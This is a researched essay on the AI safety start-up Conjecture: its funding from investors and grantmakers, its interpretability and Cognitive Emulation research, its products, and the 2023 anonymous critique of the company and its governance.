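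The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was not much bigger. Its listed grants for the second half of 2021 total about $9.6 million. Its largest grants in 2022 included $1.27 million to Redwood Research, the group that Conjecture considered closest to itself in spirit, and $2.18 million to the Alignment Research Center. Both groups had better-established researchers than Conjecture.

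Open Philanthropy could have afforded much more. It had given $30 million to OpenAI, then still a non-profit, in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's director had joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. So philanthropists did occasionally give eight-figure sums, though they might want a say in return.

The complaint about hurdles and strings is harder to assess. Grants could be slow. For its late 2022 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set a deadline of 30 August and planned to distribute about $8 million by the end of November (*SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement*, 2022). Applicants could ask for part of the money sooner, up to $200,000 from each person authorised to approve such requests. But most of the fund's grants were for general support, which recipients can spend as they choose. Small grants were not especially hard to get either, since the Long-Term Future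 Fund accepted half of the applications that it did not reject at first sight.

By the time Leahy answered Perez, the Future Fund was also offering quick decisions. He pointed out that it hadn't existed when the founders started looking for money, and acknowledged that grantmakers' reluctance to give large sums seemed "to be changing lately". His argument was therefore a better explanation of what the founders did in 2021 than a guide to what a similar company should do in April 2022.

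The wish to keep control does not by itself explain why Conjecture turned to investors, because a grant normally takes no votes away from founders. Leahy wanted the fastest route to a billion dollars that would also keep the founders in charge, so he needed unusually easy-going investors. He found them during a boom. Venture capitalists invested a record amount in 2021, and when investors compete for founders they accept terms that they would refuse in a leaner year. Technology shares and venture funding fell in 2022, although the release of ChatGPT that November soon revived interest in AI. Founders who expected to raise money repeatedly could not count on the same terms each time.

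In its launch announcement, Conjecture gave a better reason for preferring investors: there were more of them. A company that appeals to many investors can choose those that support its mission. There were few AI safety grantmakers, and they often drew on the same donors. In 2021, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund received $675,000 of Tallinn's money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An applicant who failed to convince a handful of people had few others to ask.

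### What products were supposed to add

Conjecture planned to sell software by subscription. The software would use the company's own language models through an internal interface, so its developers would not need to know how to train a model, and the machine-learning engineers could stay on research. Leahy argued that alignment would get more money this way than from grants, even after paying for the products.

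Raising money from investors can leave more for research than grants would, even after the company pays for products. If grantmakers would have given $2 million a year, and investors give $10 million, of which products use $4 million, research gets $6 million, three times as much as with grants. Research gets more from investors as long as products take less than $8 million. However, this calculation leaves out the attention products take from the founders, and the fact that investors will eventually want the company to make money. Leahy was not worried about making money because he expected products to be easy, with AI advancing so fast that opportunities were "falling from the sky like candy".

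Leahy gave a similar answer on race dynamics. He thought existing models could already support countless new products, so Conjecture didn't need to make them more capable and could compete by trying out ideas quickly. But when Perez asked how Conjecture differed from Redwood, Leahy said it was training its own large models partly because models close to the state of the art would help it make better products. The product team and the researchers would depend on the same models. If customers wanted something better, the people training those models would face pressure to improve them, however separate the two teams were.

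The founders' short timelines strengthened the case for taking investors' money. Someone who expects AGI in five years would rather have $10 million now than $2 million a year for five years, because a team hired today has time to fail at one idea and try another. The same person also has less reason to worry about what investors will expect in year eight. But if AGI arrives later than that, the company still has to find profits or new backers.

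### The attempt to raise money from effective altruists

Within months of its launch, Conjecture was looking for philanthropic money after all. Anonymous critics wrote in June 2023 that the company was actively raising money from funders in effective altruism when its team spent a month in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022. Many alignment researchers were visiting at the time. By the critics' account, three or four of the team regularly worked at the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace for people in AI safety, and about 11 came on the busiest day. The team also gave a party for a couple of hundred people, most of them researchers.

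In August 2022 Conjecture discussed its plans with the Future Fund's team and about 15 regrantors in a Slack channel. The company later called this a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organisation had gone through. It was bitter about the result because it believed that being open with the regrantors had given it a reputation among Bay Area safety leaders for not being open.

Conjecture also thought the critics had taken most of their material from the channel, either through a leak or because one of them had been in it. The critics denied this and said that more than 90% of their article came from public information and their own impressions. They did remove some figures for Conjecture's planned growth and a reference to a conversation about its early research priorities. Conjecture offered to publish the whole discussion if the other participants agreed, but does not seem to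 have done so. Neither the Future Fund nor any regrantor seems to have announced a decision.

The critics also said Conjecture tried to raise a series B, a later and usually larger sale of shares, from investors sympathetic to effective altruism. They understood the aim to be for Conjecture to become an alignment research organisation. They wrote that the round largely failed and that the company then focused on venture capitalists again. They gave neither a date nor a target, so the August discussions may have been part of the same effort. Conjecture's published reply did not answer the critics point by point and did not mention the round.

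If the critics were right, Leahy soon stopped preferring ordinary investors. He may have been following his own argument. He had said that enough philanthropic money would change the plan, and the Future Fund made such money look plentiful in the summer of 2022. Investors who cared mainly about alignment would also have let the company spend less on products.

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. It is not public whether they had already turned Conjecture down or were still considering it. Conjecture's accounts suggest that it received a good deal of new money in 2023, so its return to commercial investors may have gone better than the critics knew. They thought its hiring slowed that year mainly because it was short of funding.

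### The grants that did arrive

Conjecture received at least four grants from Open Philanthropy, all for training programmes that it hosted or helped to run.

| Awarded | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $457,380 | London office space and operations for the mentoring programme MATS |
| April 2023 | $245,000 | London extension for the third group of MATS participants |
| Probably May 2023 | $223,569 | Hosting ARENA, a course in machine-learning engineering for people interested in AI safety |
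| After May 2023 | $223,134 | Four-week course on securing advanced AI systems, for 20 people |

These grants total $1.15 million, less than 5% of what Conjecture seems to have raised from investors. The largest, described in Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*, paid for a London extension of a programme that had begun in Berkeley. The next year's grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*, continued the arrangement. Open Philanthropy split its support for ARENA between Conjecture and a separate organisation, AI Safety Support, which received $146,165. The security course, listed in Good Ventures' records, cost about $11,000 per participant.

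None of this money was for Conjecture's own research. The company had always meant to host people paid by others, and Leahy had told readers in April 2022 that its incubator for independent researchers was separate from its commercial work. The grants show that Open Philanthropy trusted Conjecture with an office and a budget, but trusting it to run a course was a much smaller commitment than funding its research for years.

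The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to Conjecture in any round from early 2022 to the main round of 2026. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) covers only "most" of the final recommendations, so a single round's list might be incomplete, but a large grant would probably have appeared in the full list by now. By late 2023 the London branch of MATS had its own company, and a Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announcement includes $282,300 for it, paid through a charity in Berkeley.

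The Long-Term Future Fund lets grantees keep their grants out of its public reports, and 52 did so between January 2022 and April 2023. These grants totaled $1.41 million, so even if one went to Conjecture, it would have been far less than the company wanted.

### Why funders held back

No grantmaker has publicly explained why it did not fund Conjecture's research. The amount Conjecture wanted was an obstacle in 2021, by Leahy's own account, and it probably remained one. The critics wrote that the effective altruism funders who did give Conjecture money gave much less than it had first asked for. It is unknown whether the investors Conjecture approached for its series B also thought its shares too expensive, because the company never published the price.

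Leahy also gave some evidence about research and governance in April 2022, when a reader asked whether the founders had consulted the AI safety community. He said that many first reactions had been positive, especially to their plans for studying the inner workings of models, but that he had also met concerns about the organisation's for-profit status, its research directions, the founders' history at EleutherAI and whether it would stay true to its aims. This is probably the best evidence available, since he had no obvious reason to invent objections to his own company, but he did not say which concerns came from funders and which from researchers. The critics, who advised against further funding, raised similar concerns a year later.

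For-profit status alone did not rule out a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $343,000 in early 2022 and $1.24 million a year later, both through a charity, to support Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company in which the Future Fund had also invested. The fund favours projects that excite at least one of its advisers over projects that all of them mildly like. Conjecture may well not have applied, since the fund keeps applicants' names private. If it did apply, it did not excite any adviser enough to get a grant.

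Pessimism was not among the concerns Leahy listed, and it did not stop others from getting grants. In late 2022 the same fund gave $170,000 to a project called Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs. Its name suggests a bleaker view than Leahy's, since he thought researchers could solve alignment if they had a century. In 2023 the fund announced $20,000 for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and $88,900 for another group seeking a moratorium. Later grants were larger, with $1.6 million going to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025 and about $1.5 million to PauseAI's global organisation in 2026, including $480,000 from Moskovitz. Tallinn has worried about AI for many years, so his choices may not reflect those of other donors, but he was one of the few people who could have paid for a large part of Conjecture's work.

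Pessimism may still have hurt the company indirectly. Conjecture blamed its poor relations with Bay Area safety leaders on strategic disagreements, especially its criticism of people in effective altruism who had funded or supported OpenAI and Anthropic. Founders who think such companies will probably kill everyone are bound to object to funding them, and some of the people they criticised also advised on grants. Conjecture's critics replied that many others in the field held similar views and that those views had played no part in their assessment.

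## What did the money buy, and did products pay for the research?

Conjecture spent its money mainly on staff, who numbered more than 20 by 2023, and on computing power to build and study language models. In 2022 it pursued several kinds of alignment research at once, and by its own account most of this work made little difference. It then concentrated on Cognitive Emulation, which it hoped would be safer than ordinary language models and easier to sell. It released products from 2023, but no public evidence shows that they earned enough to pay for research.

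### What the researchers tried in 2022

The founders wrote that November in Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) that most of their efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". This was frank for a company then advertising more than nine jobs. They were also applying a demanding standard, because they expected AGI soon and asked whether each project had made catastrophe less likely. Respectable but slow research could fail.

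The interpretability team tried to work out how neural networks arrive at their answers. Studying one neuron at a time is of limited use, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Black, Lee Sharkey and their colleagues suggested studying regions of the network's input instead. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. These thresholds divide the possible inputs into regions called polytopes, and within each one the whole network behaves like a linear formula. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) gives 0 when x is below 0, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 2x − 1 above that, so it has three regions.

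The team found that regions mixed unrelated meanings less than neurons did. But the founders judged that this "polytope lens" had negligible practical value so far, because it gave no guidance on what to do differently when studying a network. They also thought the team had spent too long polishing the paper.

Sparse coding was another approach to the same problem. A network may store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of these combinations and represents the first network's activity at any moment using just a few of them. Conjecture's report on the method, with Sharkey as lead author, came out in December 2022, just after the retrospective. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind later used sparse autoencoders on much larger models. This may have been Conjecture's most useful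 line of research, although the technique already existed and other researchers were also working on it.

Two people who shared the pseudonym janus wrote "Simulators", an essay about language models like GPT-3. A model that has learned to predict text can continue a saint's speech or a murderer's, so "Simulators" argued that it is better understood as a simulator that can produce many characters, depending on the text it receives, than as one character with its own aims. If this is right, the question "what does the model want?" could have a different answer for each character. The essay was popular, but the founders reported that experienced alignment researchers had not found it helpful. The founders regretted spending months on one essay when shorter projects might have settled more disagreements.

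Conjecture also ran Refine, a programme meant to produce researchers with radically new approaches to alignment. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), adamShimi, who ran the programme, concluded that none of the five participants had met this goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to established approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had turned to helping the field grow, and the fifth needed more training. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (a related community interested in reasoning and AI risk), which was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. The participants wrote about 25 posts and said they would highly recommend the programme. The standard was harsh, since few newcomers to any field invent a new approach within months. Conjecture still decided not to repeat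 Refine, partly because MATS was already training new researchers well.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) dealt with ideas that might speed up AI development. It divided projects into secret, private and public ones. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, and anyone who intentionally leaked one would lose their job. The founders did not just trust everybody, because even small individual risks of a leak add up. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^30, or 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%. The founders hoped other organisations would adopt similar rules, but by November 2022 none had done so publicly and they knew of only one that had done so privately.

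The policy also makes it harder to say what the money bought. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* page lists 59 posts by and about the company, but outsiders cannot tell how much research was never posted.

Raising money took time away from research too. The founders wrote that approaching the usual alignment funders had taken much longer than they expected and occupied senior staff. They had also spent a few months making their research easier for funders to understand, which slowed it down. They thought in hindsight that Conjecture should have started on products earlier and focused more on venture capitalists. The founders had changed their work just in the hope of a grant, and they could easily do the same for an investor.

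### The switch to Cognitive Emulation

The founders said in the retrospective that they still thought it best to have many teams working on different alignment ideas, but that they lacked the money for this and would concentrate on one agenda. They introduced that agenda the following February in Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023).

A CoEm system was meant to solve a problem by taking the kinds of steps a person would take. Suppose a business wants to know whether a supplier has overcharged it. An ordinary language model can read the contract and the invoice and give an answer, but nobody can be sure how it got there. A CoEm system might use one model to find the price in the contract and another to find the price on the invoice. Ordinary code would subtract one from the other, and a person would look at any difference. People could read the result of each step, so if the answer was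 wrong, they could find the faulty step and fix it.

The founders called computation "Magic" if it worked but nobody understood why. The language models in a CoEm system would still contain Magic, but each would do a narrow job, and developers would track where they used each one. The founders wanted to copy the logic of human thought, which did not require copying the brain.

The founders expected CoEm to be safer mainly because it would keep a system's abilities within the human range. People have long experience of managing one another, and their laws and institutions are built on the assumption that nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else. As a test, the founders proposed that an organisation should be able to replace people with CoEm systems without drastically changing how it behaves. They also expected developers to know what a system could do before releasing it, whereas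 users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release.

The founders wanted to use CoEm systems to speed up alignment research before anyone built AGI, but did not intend CoEm to solve alignment completely. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) argued that a successful CoEm system would leave misuse as the main danger. Malicious or careless people could still do harm with it, but it should not pursue aims that nobody had given it.

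The proposal has some obvious difficulties. Small errors accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, a chain of 10 steps is right about 90% of the time and a chain of 100 only 37%. Much of human skill is intuition that people cannot break into steps, and the founders counted a lot of it as Magic. Parts that are each no better than a person may also add up to something superhuman, just as a large company can design an aircraft that no employee could design alone.

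Competition may be an even bigger problem. The founders accepted that CoEm was a slower way to AGI and compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue took a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself by playing games. Developers who don't care whether they understand their systems could therefore overtake a company that does. Conjecture also withheld most technical details, so outsiders could not judge whether it had answers to these problems.

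On LessWrong, readers of *Cognitive Emulation* disagreed about the switch. One said it massively reduced their expectations of the company. They thought a small organisation should make things others can use, as Conjecture had done with interpretability and "Simulators", whereas CoEm would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Another welcomed a really different approach and liked research that would either achieve very little or succeed spectacularly. Venture capitalists usually make bets of this kind, so CoEm suited them better than the earlier research did, whatever its merits for alignment.

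Many of the people behind the earlier research left around this time. The two people who wrote "Simulators" had gone by the end of 2022, and many interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after the switch. The switch may not have been their only reason, but Leahy gave them little encouragement to stay. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, he argued that interpretability research was likely to do more harm than good by default. Four months earlier, the founders had written that the interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the six before that.

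### Verbalize, enterprise customers and Tactics

When Conjecture announced itself in April 2022, it suggested it might sell access to useful models, tools for interpreting models, or a complete application. The interpretability tools would have been closest to its research. By November it was building a product team and setting up a separate brand, Lemma Labs. It planned to make many demonstrations quickly and let outsiders test them to see which ones people liked.

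Conjecture's first product was Verbalize, a subscription service for transcribing speech, which it released in early 2023. The anonymous critics of June 2023 found it easy to use but thought it no more powerful than free alternatives such as OpenAI's Whisper. They did not think it had succeeded commercially, though it had been on sale for only a few months. Transcription had little to do with alignment, so the main reason to build it was to make money.

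CoEm offered a way to make the product and the research the same thing. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) argued that businesses want a system that does exactly what they tell it to, not "a quirky brain in a jar with a personality disorder". He wrote that a CoEm system might write worse poetry than GPT-4 but would complete ten simple tasks in order every time. A company that has to explain its decisions to a regulator might well pay for that reliability and for the ability to inspect each step. But the reliability depended on getting each step perfectly right, and Leahy gave no test results to show that Conjecture could.

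He said Conjecture was working with its first enterprise customers and wanted a few more. He did not name the customers or say what they paid, so they may have been paying for a finished system or trying out an early version for little or nothing.

He also wrote that the company was "all in on CoEm", but CoEm had become a more distant goal by the end of the year. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, described five phases of work and put CoEm last. The first four were a platform for running AI programs, a programming language for writing them, methods for combining many programs into larger systems, and a way to control what a model learns. They had done some work on the later phases, but they offered the public Tactics, the platform, and CTAC, the language, which they called an early proof of concept. They invited readers to join an alpha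 test, which usually means trying software that is not ready for general sale.

The roadmap was partly an advertisement, yet it began with a warning that AI on its current path would be able to replace all of humanity, which was "unlikely to survive such a transition". The founders evidently did not think this would put customers off. In the same month, Conjecture published guides to using Tactics to make a text-based game and a copy of Infinite Craft, in which players combine words to make new ones. These would have appealed more to individual programmers than to the enterprises Leahy had been looking for in February.

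Leahy and Alfour also wanted to train an "empty" language model, which would learn general patterns but no facts. Developers could then add only the knowledge an application needed and check what the model did with it. This research would have been close to the centre of their safety agenda, but they said it was too expensive and asked anyone interested in funding it to get in touch. If products had been making much money by then, they could presumably have at least started it.

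### Did products pay for research, or take staff from it?

Conjecture does not seem to have published revenue figures, but its probable loss of £4 million to £5 million in 2024 means sales fell well short of costs. At, say, £10 a month, it would have needed about 38,000 more subscribers to cover a loss of £4.6 million, even if they had cost nothing to serve.

Staff numbers provide a rough test of Leahy's expectation that products would not take people away from alignment.

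| When | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 4 | Initial team |
| March 2022 | 8 | Three founders and five early employees |
| April 2023 | At least 23 | Answers to the staff survey |
| 2023 | About 25 | Company register |
| February 2024 | About 20 | Leahy's account |
| 2024 | 21 | Company register |

The critics estimated in June 2023 that about a third of Conjecture's staff worked on products, which would be about seven of the at least 22 employees they counted. The other 15 or so were almost twice as many as the whole company had employed in March 2022. On these figures, Conjecture could have built its product team without shrinking its research, though the 15 include operations and policy staff. The figures do not show whether any of the seven had moved from research, or whether the company would have hired more researchers if it had not needed a product team.

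As Conjecture developed CoEm, its product work and safety research became harder to separate. A programmer who made CTAC more reliable was improving a product and, if the founders were right, helping to make AI safer. This was convenient for a company that needed commercial investors. Leahy dated the first ideas for CoEm to late summer 2022, when Conjecture was still hoping for money from effective altruists, so he and Alfour probably did not invent it to please venture capitalists. By the time they announced it, though, FTX had collapsed and they needed something investors would pay for.

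Products may have paid for research indirectly, because investors expected to profit from them. Investors seem to have put in roughly $25 million. If products took a third of that money as well as a third of the staff, about $17 million was left for everything else, far more than grantmakers gave. So Leahy was probably right that investors would pay for more research than grantmakers would, even after the cost of building products. But he was much too optimistic about how easily those products would make money, and without enough sales the company still depended on investors to provide more.

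## What did critics say about the model, and how did Conjecture answer?

In June 2023 two anonymous critics warned that Conjecture's investors would push it to build products, and that little except the founders' goodwill would keep it working on safety. They advised people not to fund it and, at first, not to work there. Conjecture called their critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point, so other people wrote most of the detailed defence in the comments.

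The two critics wrote under the name Omega on LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The main author was not technical but knew the effective altruism community. The other was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience. They were writing a series on safety organisations that had received more than $10 million a year and had faced little outside scrutiny. They had already covered Redwood Research.

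The critics wanted to help newcomers, who tended to apply to the most prominent organisations because they never heard the criticism that circulated in private. The critics deliberately focused on faults, arguing that organisations already advertise their strengths. One reader replied that they should give each point the weight it deserved and not try to offset other people's publicity.

The critics used published research, interviews, conversations with employees and other well-informed people, and their own observations. Before publishing, they sent drafts to Conjecture and to researchers who they thought might disagree. They stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, and warned readers not to assume that they had nothing to gain. They could not name several of their sources. They also could not say which events they had witnessed themselves, because this might have identified them.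 Readers therefore cannot tell whether a given allegation came from a former employee, a rival or one of the critics.

### Would investors push it towards products?

The critics doubted Conjecture's argument, made at its launch, that it could raise money quickly from investors and still be free to expand alignment research. They thought the company would need a route to profit before it could raise more, because many of its backers cared little about alignment.

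The critics also explained how a successful product could worsen race dynamics. If Conjecture built a popular application on its own language model, a competitor could copy the idea and run it on a better model rented from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to join the race by training an equally good model, or rent one and pay the companies it wanted to stop. Even if neither happened, its success would encourage investors to put more money into AI generally. The critics acknowledged that some products might be hard to copy, but Verbalize, the transcription service, already had several competitors.

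The claim about general enthusiasm was weak by June 2023. ChatGPT had been out for seven months, and investors hardly needed a small London company to show them that language models could make money. The claim about copying was stronger, because Leahy himself had said that models close to the state of the art would help Conjecture make better products.

The critics thought something similar had already happened at EleutherAI. CoreWeave had given the volunteers computing power and then used their models to sell a commercial service. Emad Mostaque had recruited much of Stability AI's first team from EleutherAI's chat server, and the company raised $100 million to train large models. The critics suspected that EleutherAI had produced little safety research partly because it wanted to please its sponsors. EleutherAI had no investors, so if the critics were right, donors with commercial interests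 can also divert an organisation from its goals.

Conjecture answered that the critics were blaming the wrong people. It said that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors or the market demanded it. It pointed out that none of their leaders had signed that spring's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It also cited a pitch deck in which Anthropic planned to train a model far larger than its competitors' models. In the same deck, Anthropic predicted that nobody could catch up with the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026.

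This was a reasonable claim about who was driving the race, and the critics agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic contributed far more to it than Conjecture did. But they replied that other companies' faults did not remove their concerns about Conjecture, which had not said what it would do if its investors wanted faster growth than its research allowed. Conjecture's best evidence, Anthropic's pitch deck, was also a little awkward for a company that relied on investors itself. Anthropic's leaders may have wanted to build superintelligence anyway, but they evidently expected the prospect of an unbeatable lead to attract money.

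### Did investors and effective altruists hear different pitches?

The critics alleged that Conjecture had described itself to investors as mainly a product company and to effective altruist funders as mainly a safety organisation. An unnamed, experienced safety researcher recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, although its main focus was safety.

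The recollection does not prove deception, even if it is accurate. A company can be very interested in products and still care more about safety, and Leahy had said openly in April 2022 that he wanted products to pay for research. People raising money usually stress what their audience cares about. The pitch would have been dishonest if it led investors to expect priorities the founders did not intend to follow, or if it led philanthropists to expect that products would come second when the company had promised investors the opposite.

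The main objection came from a commenter called Marius, who said that investors had known what the founders were trying to do. He had heard from staff that Leahy was very direct about wanting to prevent catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was not persuaded, because he thought it reasonable to presume that venture capitalists want profit and saw no strong reason to believe Conjecture's staff over the critics' sources. After some discussion, he called both positions reasonable.

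Omega added that the sources who had not spoken to investors had spoken to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations. The critics were "fairly confident" that the company presented itself differently to different groups. But they did not think Leahy had hidden his interest in alignment, which would have been almost impossible given how publicly he had discussed it, and they accepted that he might have been more open with some investors than with others. They said readers could reasonably discount the allegation because the evidence was confidential.

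The critics said their sources were probably closer to the meetings than Marius's were. When they asked him how close his contacts had been to the negotiations, he said he could not share that. Outsiders cannot check either account, and since there were at least eight investors, both could be partly true. Conjecture said only that the critics had obscured the private conversations too much for it to respond. The allegation remains unproved, though a 2022 pitch deck or a few investors willing to say what they had heard might settle it.

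If it is true, investors who heard mostly about products may have paid for the product plan, and we could then infer little from Leahy's public pessimism about what persuaded them.

The critics also suggested that Leahy's opinions might follow his incentives. He had championed open models at EleutherAI, where openness won him support, and then secrecy once he was working with more cautious people. They found him overconfident too, citing his 99% probability that AGI would arrive by 2100. Omega's "charitable interpretation" was that he expressed himself more strongly than he felt. The other interpretation implies that he adjusted his alarm to suit funders, which would be serious for anyone who wanted to know whether funders reward alarm.

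Two commenters objected that punishing people for changing their minds would discourage them from doing so. The suggestion also doesn't fit the chronology very well. In July 2021, Leahy was already warning that unaligned AGI would be fatal, while he was still releasing open models and before he had investors to please. He did change his policy on publishing research, but he had explained why.

### The proposal for a springing board

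The critics accepted that founders who control a company can resist investors, but they worried that nobody could resist the founders. Employees are often an important check on technology companies. Google dropped a military contract after its staff protested, and some of OpenAI's researchers left to found Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI was making AI more dangerous. Under Conjecture's infohazard policy, Leahy had access to every secret project, but other employees might not know that some of the projects existed, and they could not protest about work they had never heard of.

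The infohazard policy had no legal force, as far as the critics knew. Either Leahy or a majority of the owners could change it. The critics saw it as a statement of what the founders currently wanted, not a lasting commitment, though Conjecture had presented it as a reason to trust the company more than its rivals.

The critics proposed what they called "springing governance". The founders would keep control while the company was small, but control of the votes would pass to a board of outside advisers when the company met a trigger condition written into its rules. The critics suggested triggers such as signs that AGI was imminent, a certain total of investment, or a certain valuation. The founders and investors would keep their financial stakes.

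For example, suppose the founders own two-thirds of the shares, investors own the rest, and the trigger is a valuation of $1 billion. The founders run the company as they like until it reaches that valuation, and then the outside board decides whether to release a model or accept a takeover. If the board sells the company for $1.2 billion, the founders still get $800 million, but they could not force or block the sale. The founders would agree to this while the company was worth little, before they knew how tempting a large offer would be.

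The rule's effect would depend on its trigger. A trigger set at a billion-dollar valuation would have made no difference at Conjecture, which was probably never worth even $100 million. A trigger of $10 million in investment would have taken effect almost immediately. If the trigger were "signs that AGI is imminent", someone would have to judge them, and founders who had planned since 2022 as if AGI were five years away could have said that the signs were already there. The founders would also need to make the rule hard to repeal, or they could remove it just before it took effect.

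Conjecture's reply did not discuss the proposal. The company's leaders might have disliked handing power to outsiders, since they thought much of the AI safety establishment had helped the companies building superintelligence. The critics did say that the board should consist of people Conjecture considered suitable. But a founder who trusts his own judgement more than anyone else's will still see such a board as a risk, even if a donor who is unsure about him sees it as a safeguard.

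The critics wanted Conjecture to match the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic before it received more money from effective altruists. A non-profit controlled OpenAI and capped its investors' profits, and Anthropic reportedly had a committee of outsiders who could change its board. One commenter found the comparison absurd, because OpenAI's structure had not stopped it from becoming what he thought might be the most destructive organisation so far. He gave Conjecture more credit for having an infohazard policy at all.

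In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not keep the company running without the staff. A springing board at Conjecture could have faced the same problem, especially if it knew less about the secret projects than Leahy did.

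### Was the research worth $10 million?

The critics considered most of Conjecture's published research weak. They thought all of it together would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than the standard for a main conference paper. They complained that Conjecture's posts often failed to separate evidence from speculation, and that the company had hired more than 20 people before finding a promising direction. They preferred the work of Redwood, which had a similar budget, and of the Alignment Research Center, whose theory team had three people.

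Marius replied that this was the wrong way to judge high-risk research. A group doing such research tries many ideas in the hope that one will matter a great deal, so most of its early results will look poor. He thought funders should ask whether the group's process was likely to produce a success eventually. He credited Conjecture with noticing that its first projects were slow, switching to short ones and publishing the preliminary results. He also knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of its work on sparse coding.

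Shah asked how anyone could make funding decisions on that basis, since every unsuccessful group can say its breakthrough is still to come. A defender of the process needs to give reasons to expect this team in particular to succeed.

A simple calculation shows how strong both arguments are. Suppose a good team has a 10% chance of a major success on each project, and a poor team has a 1% chance. The chance of having no major success after ten projects is 0.9^10, or 35%, for the good team and 0.99^10, or 90%, for the poor team. A funder who initially thought the two equally likely should, after seeing ten failures, put the chance that the team is poor at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.35), or 72%. Ten failures are therefore real evidence against a team, but far from conclusive.

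In July the critics added that $10 million could pay for 33 person-years of work at $300,000 each, which should be enough to produce something even under a high-risk strategy. But Conjecture had not spent all the money it had raised, so the critics were comparing what it had published with several times the resources that had gone into it. The first research agenda lasted from March to November 2022. At the company's 2024 spending rate, those eight months would have cost about $4 million, and it had fewer staff for most of that time. An average of 15 employees would have worked ten person-years. Marius understood that only about eight people had contributed to the public research, which makes about five person-years.

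They also based their detailed judgement on three pieces of work that Conjecture's leaders had been excited about in 2022: "Simulators", the polytope research and the infohazard policy. They mentioned the report on sparse autoencoders, which later looked like the company's most useful work, only in their list of outputs. This supports Marius's view that early results are hard to judge, but it reflects less well on Conjecture's process. Trying many ideas works only if someone recognises the good ones and keeps working on them, and by then the company had moved to Cognitive Emulation and the report's lead author had left.

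Conjecture conceded more about its research than about any other subject. It agreed that its output had been weak and said it had already admitted this publicly. But it objected that the critics had focused on its old strategy and not engaged with its new one, Cognitive Emulation. The critics replied that Conjecture had published too little about the new strategy for them to do so, and suggested that it show the details to a few trusted researchers if it could not publish them.

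Several commenters wrote about working at the company. One had heard at least half a dozen stories from people who had worked there or considered it, none of them positive, and said that Conjecture had cancelled an interpretability workshop after some participants had flown to Britain. A current employee said that they and all six colleagues they had asked enjoyed working there. A former employee also recommended it. Neither set of stories is a fair sample, because unhappy employees tend to leave and former employees tend to have complaints.

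### Did alarm cost it credibility with politicians?

By 2023 Leahy was spending much of his time talking to politicians and journalists. The critics welcomed more public awareness of the danger but thought his way of raising it might be alarmist. They disliked his habit of calling advanced AI "god-like" in interviews. They had heard that Conjecture exaggerated its standing among safety researchers when it spoke to government, and that its approaches were reducing goodwill among policymakers. If officials came to associate the whole subject with exaggeration, they might be less willing to listen to other groups.

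This concern is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five groups are each deciding whether to take a frightening message to ministers, and four conclude that it would do more harm than good. If the fifth goes ahead, ministers hear the message anyway. The group that most overestimates the benefit is the most likely to act, so each group has a reason to consult the others first.

Conjecture suspected that complaints about its "unilateral action" were really about its disagreements with safety leaders in the San Francisco Bay Area, but the critics denied this. One commenter found the accusation against Conjecture ironic because, he said, effective altruists had helped start the AI race by supporting DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also asked what was wrong with raising the alarm if the situation was alarming.

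Asked to explain their criticism of Conjecture's expertise, the critics said that its people were below the level of leading researchers elsewhere, mainly because their research was poor. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley replied that governments need other qualities in an adviser, who should have thought hard about the problem, understand AI and know the range of opinion in the field. He thought Leahy did reasonably well by these standards, and said he could name closer to ten than a hundred people who were more expert. He would have objected if Conjecture had presented controversial views to officials as the consensus, but the critics had not accused it of that.

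Readers could not judge whether Conjecture had damaged relations with policymakers. A commenter signing as JWS told Omega that the writers, the sources and the policymakers were all anonymous, so the dispute came down to one side's word against the other's. JWS also noted that, being anonymous, the writers could not draw on any trust they had earned under their own names.

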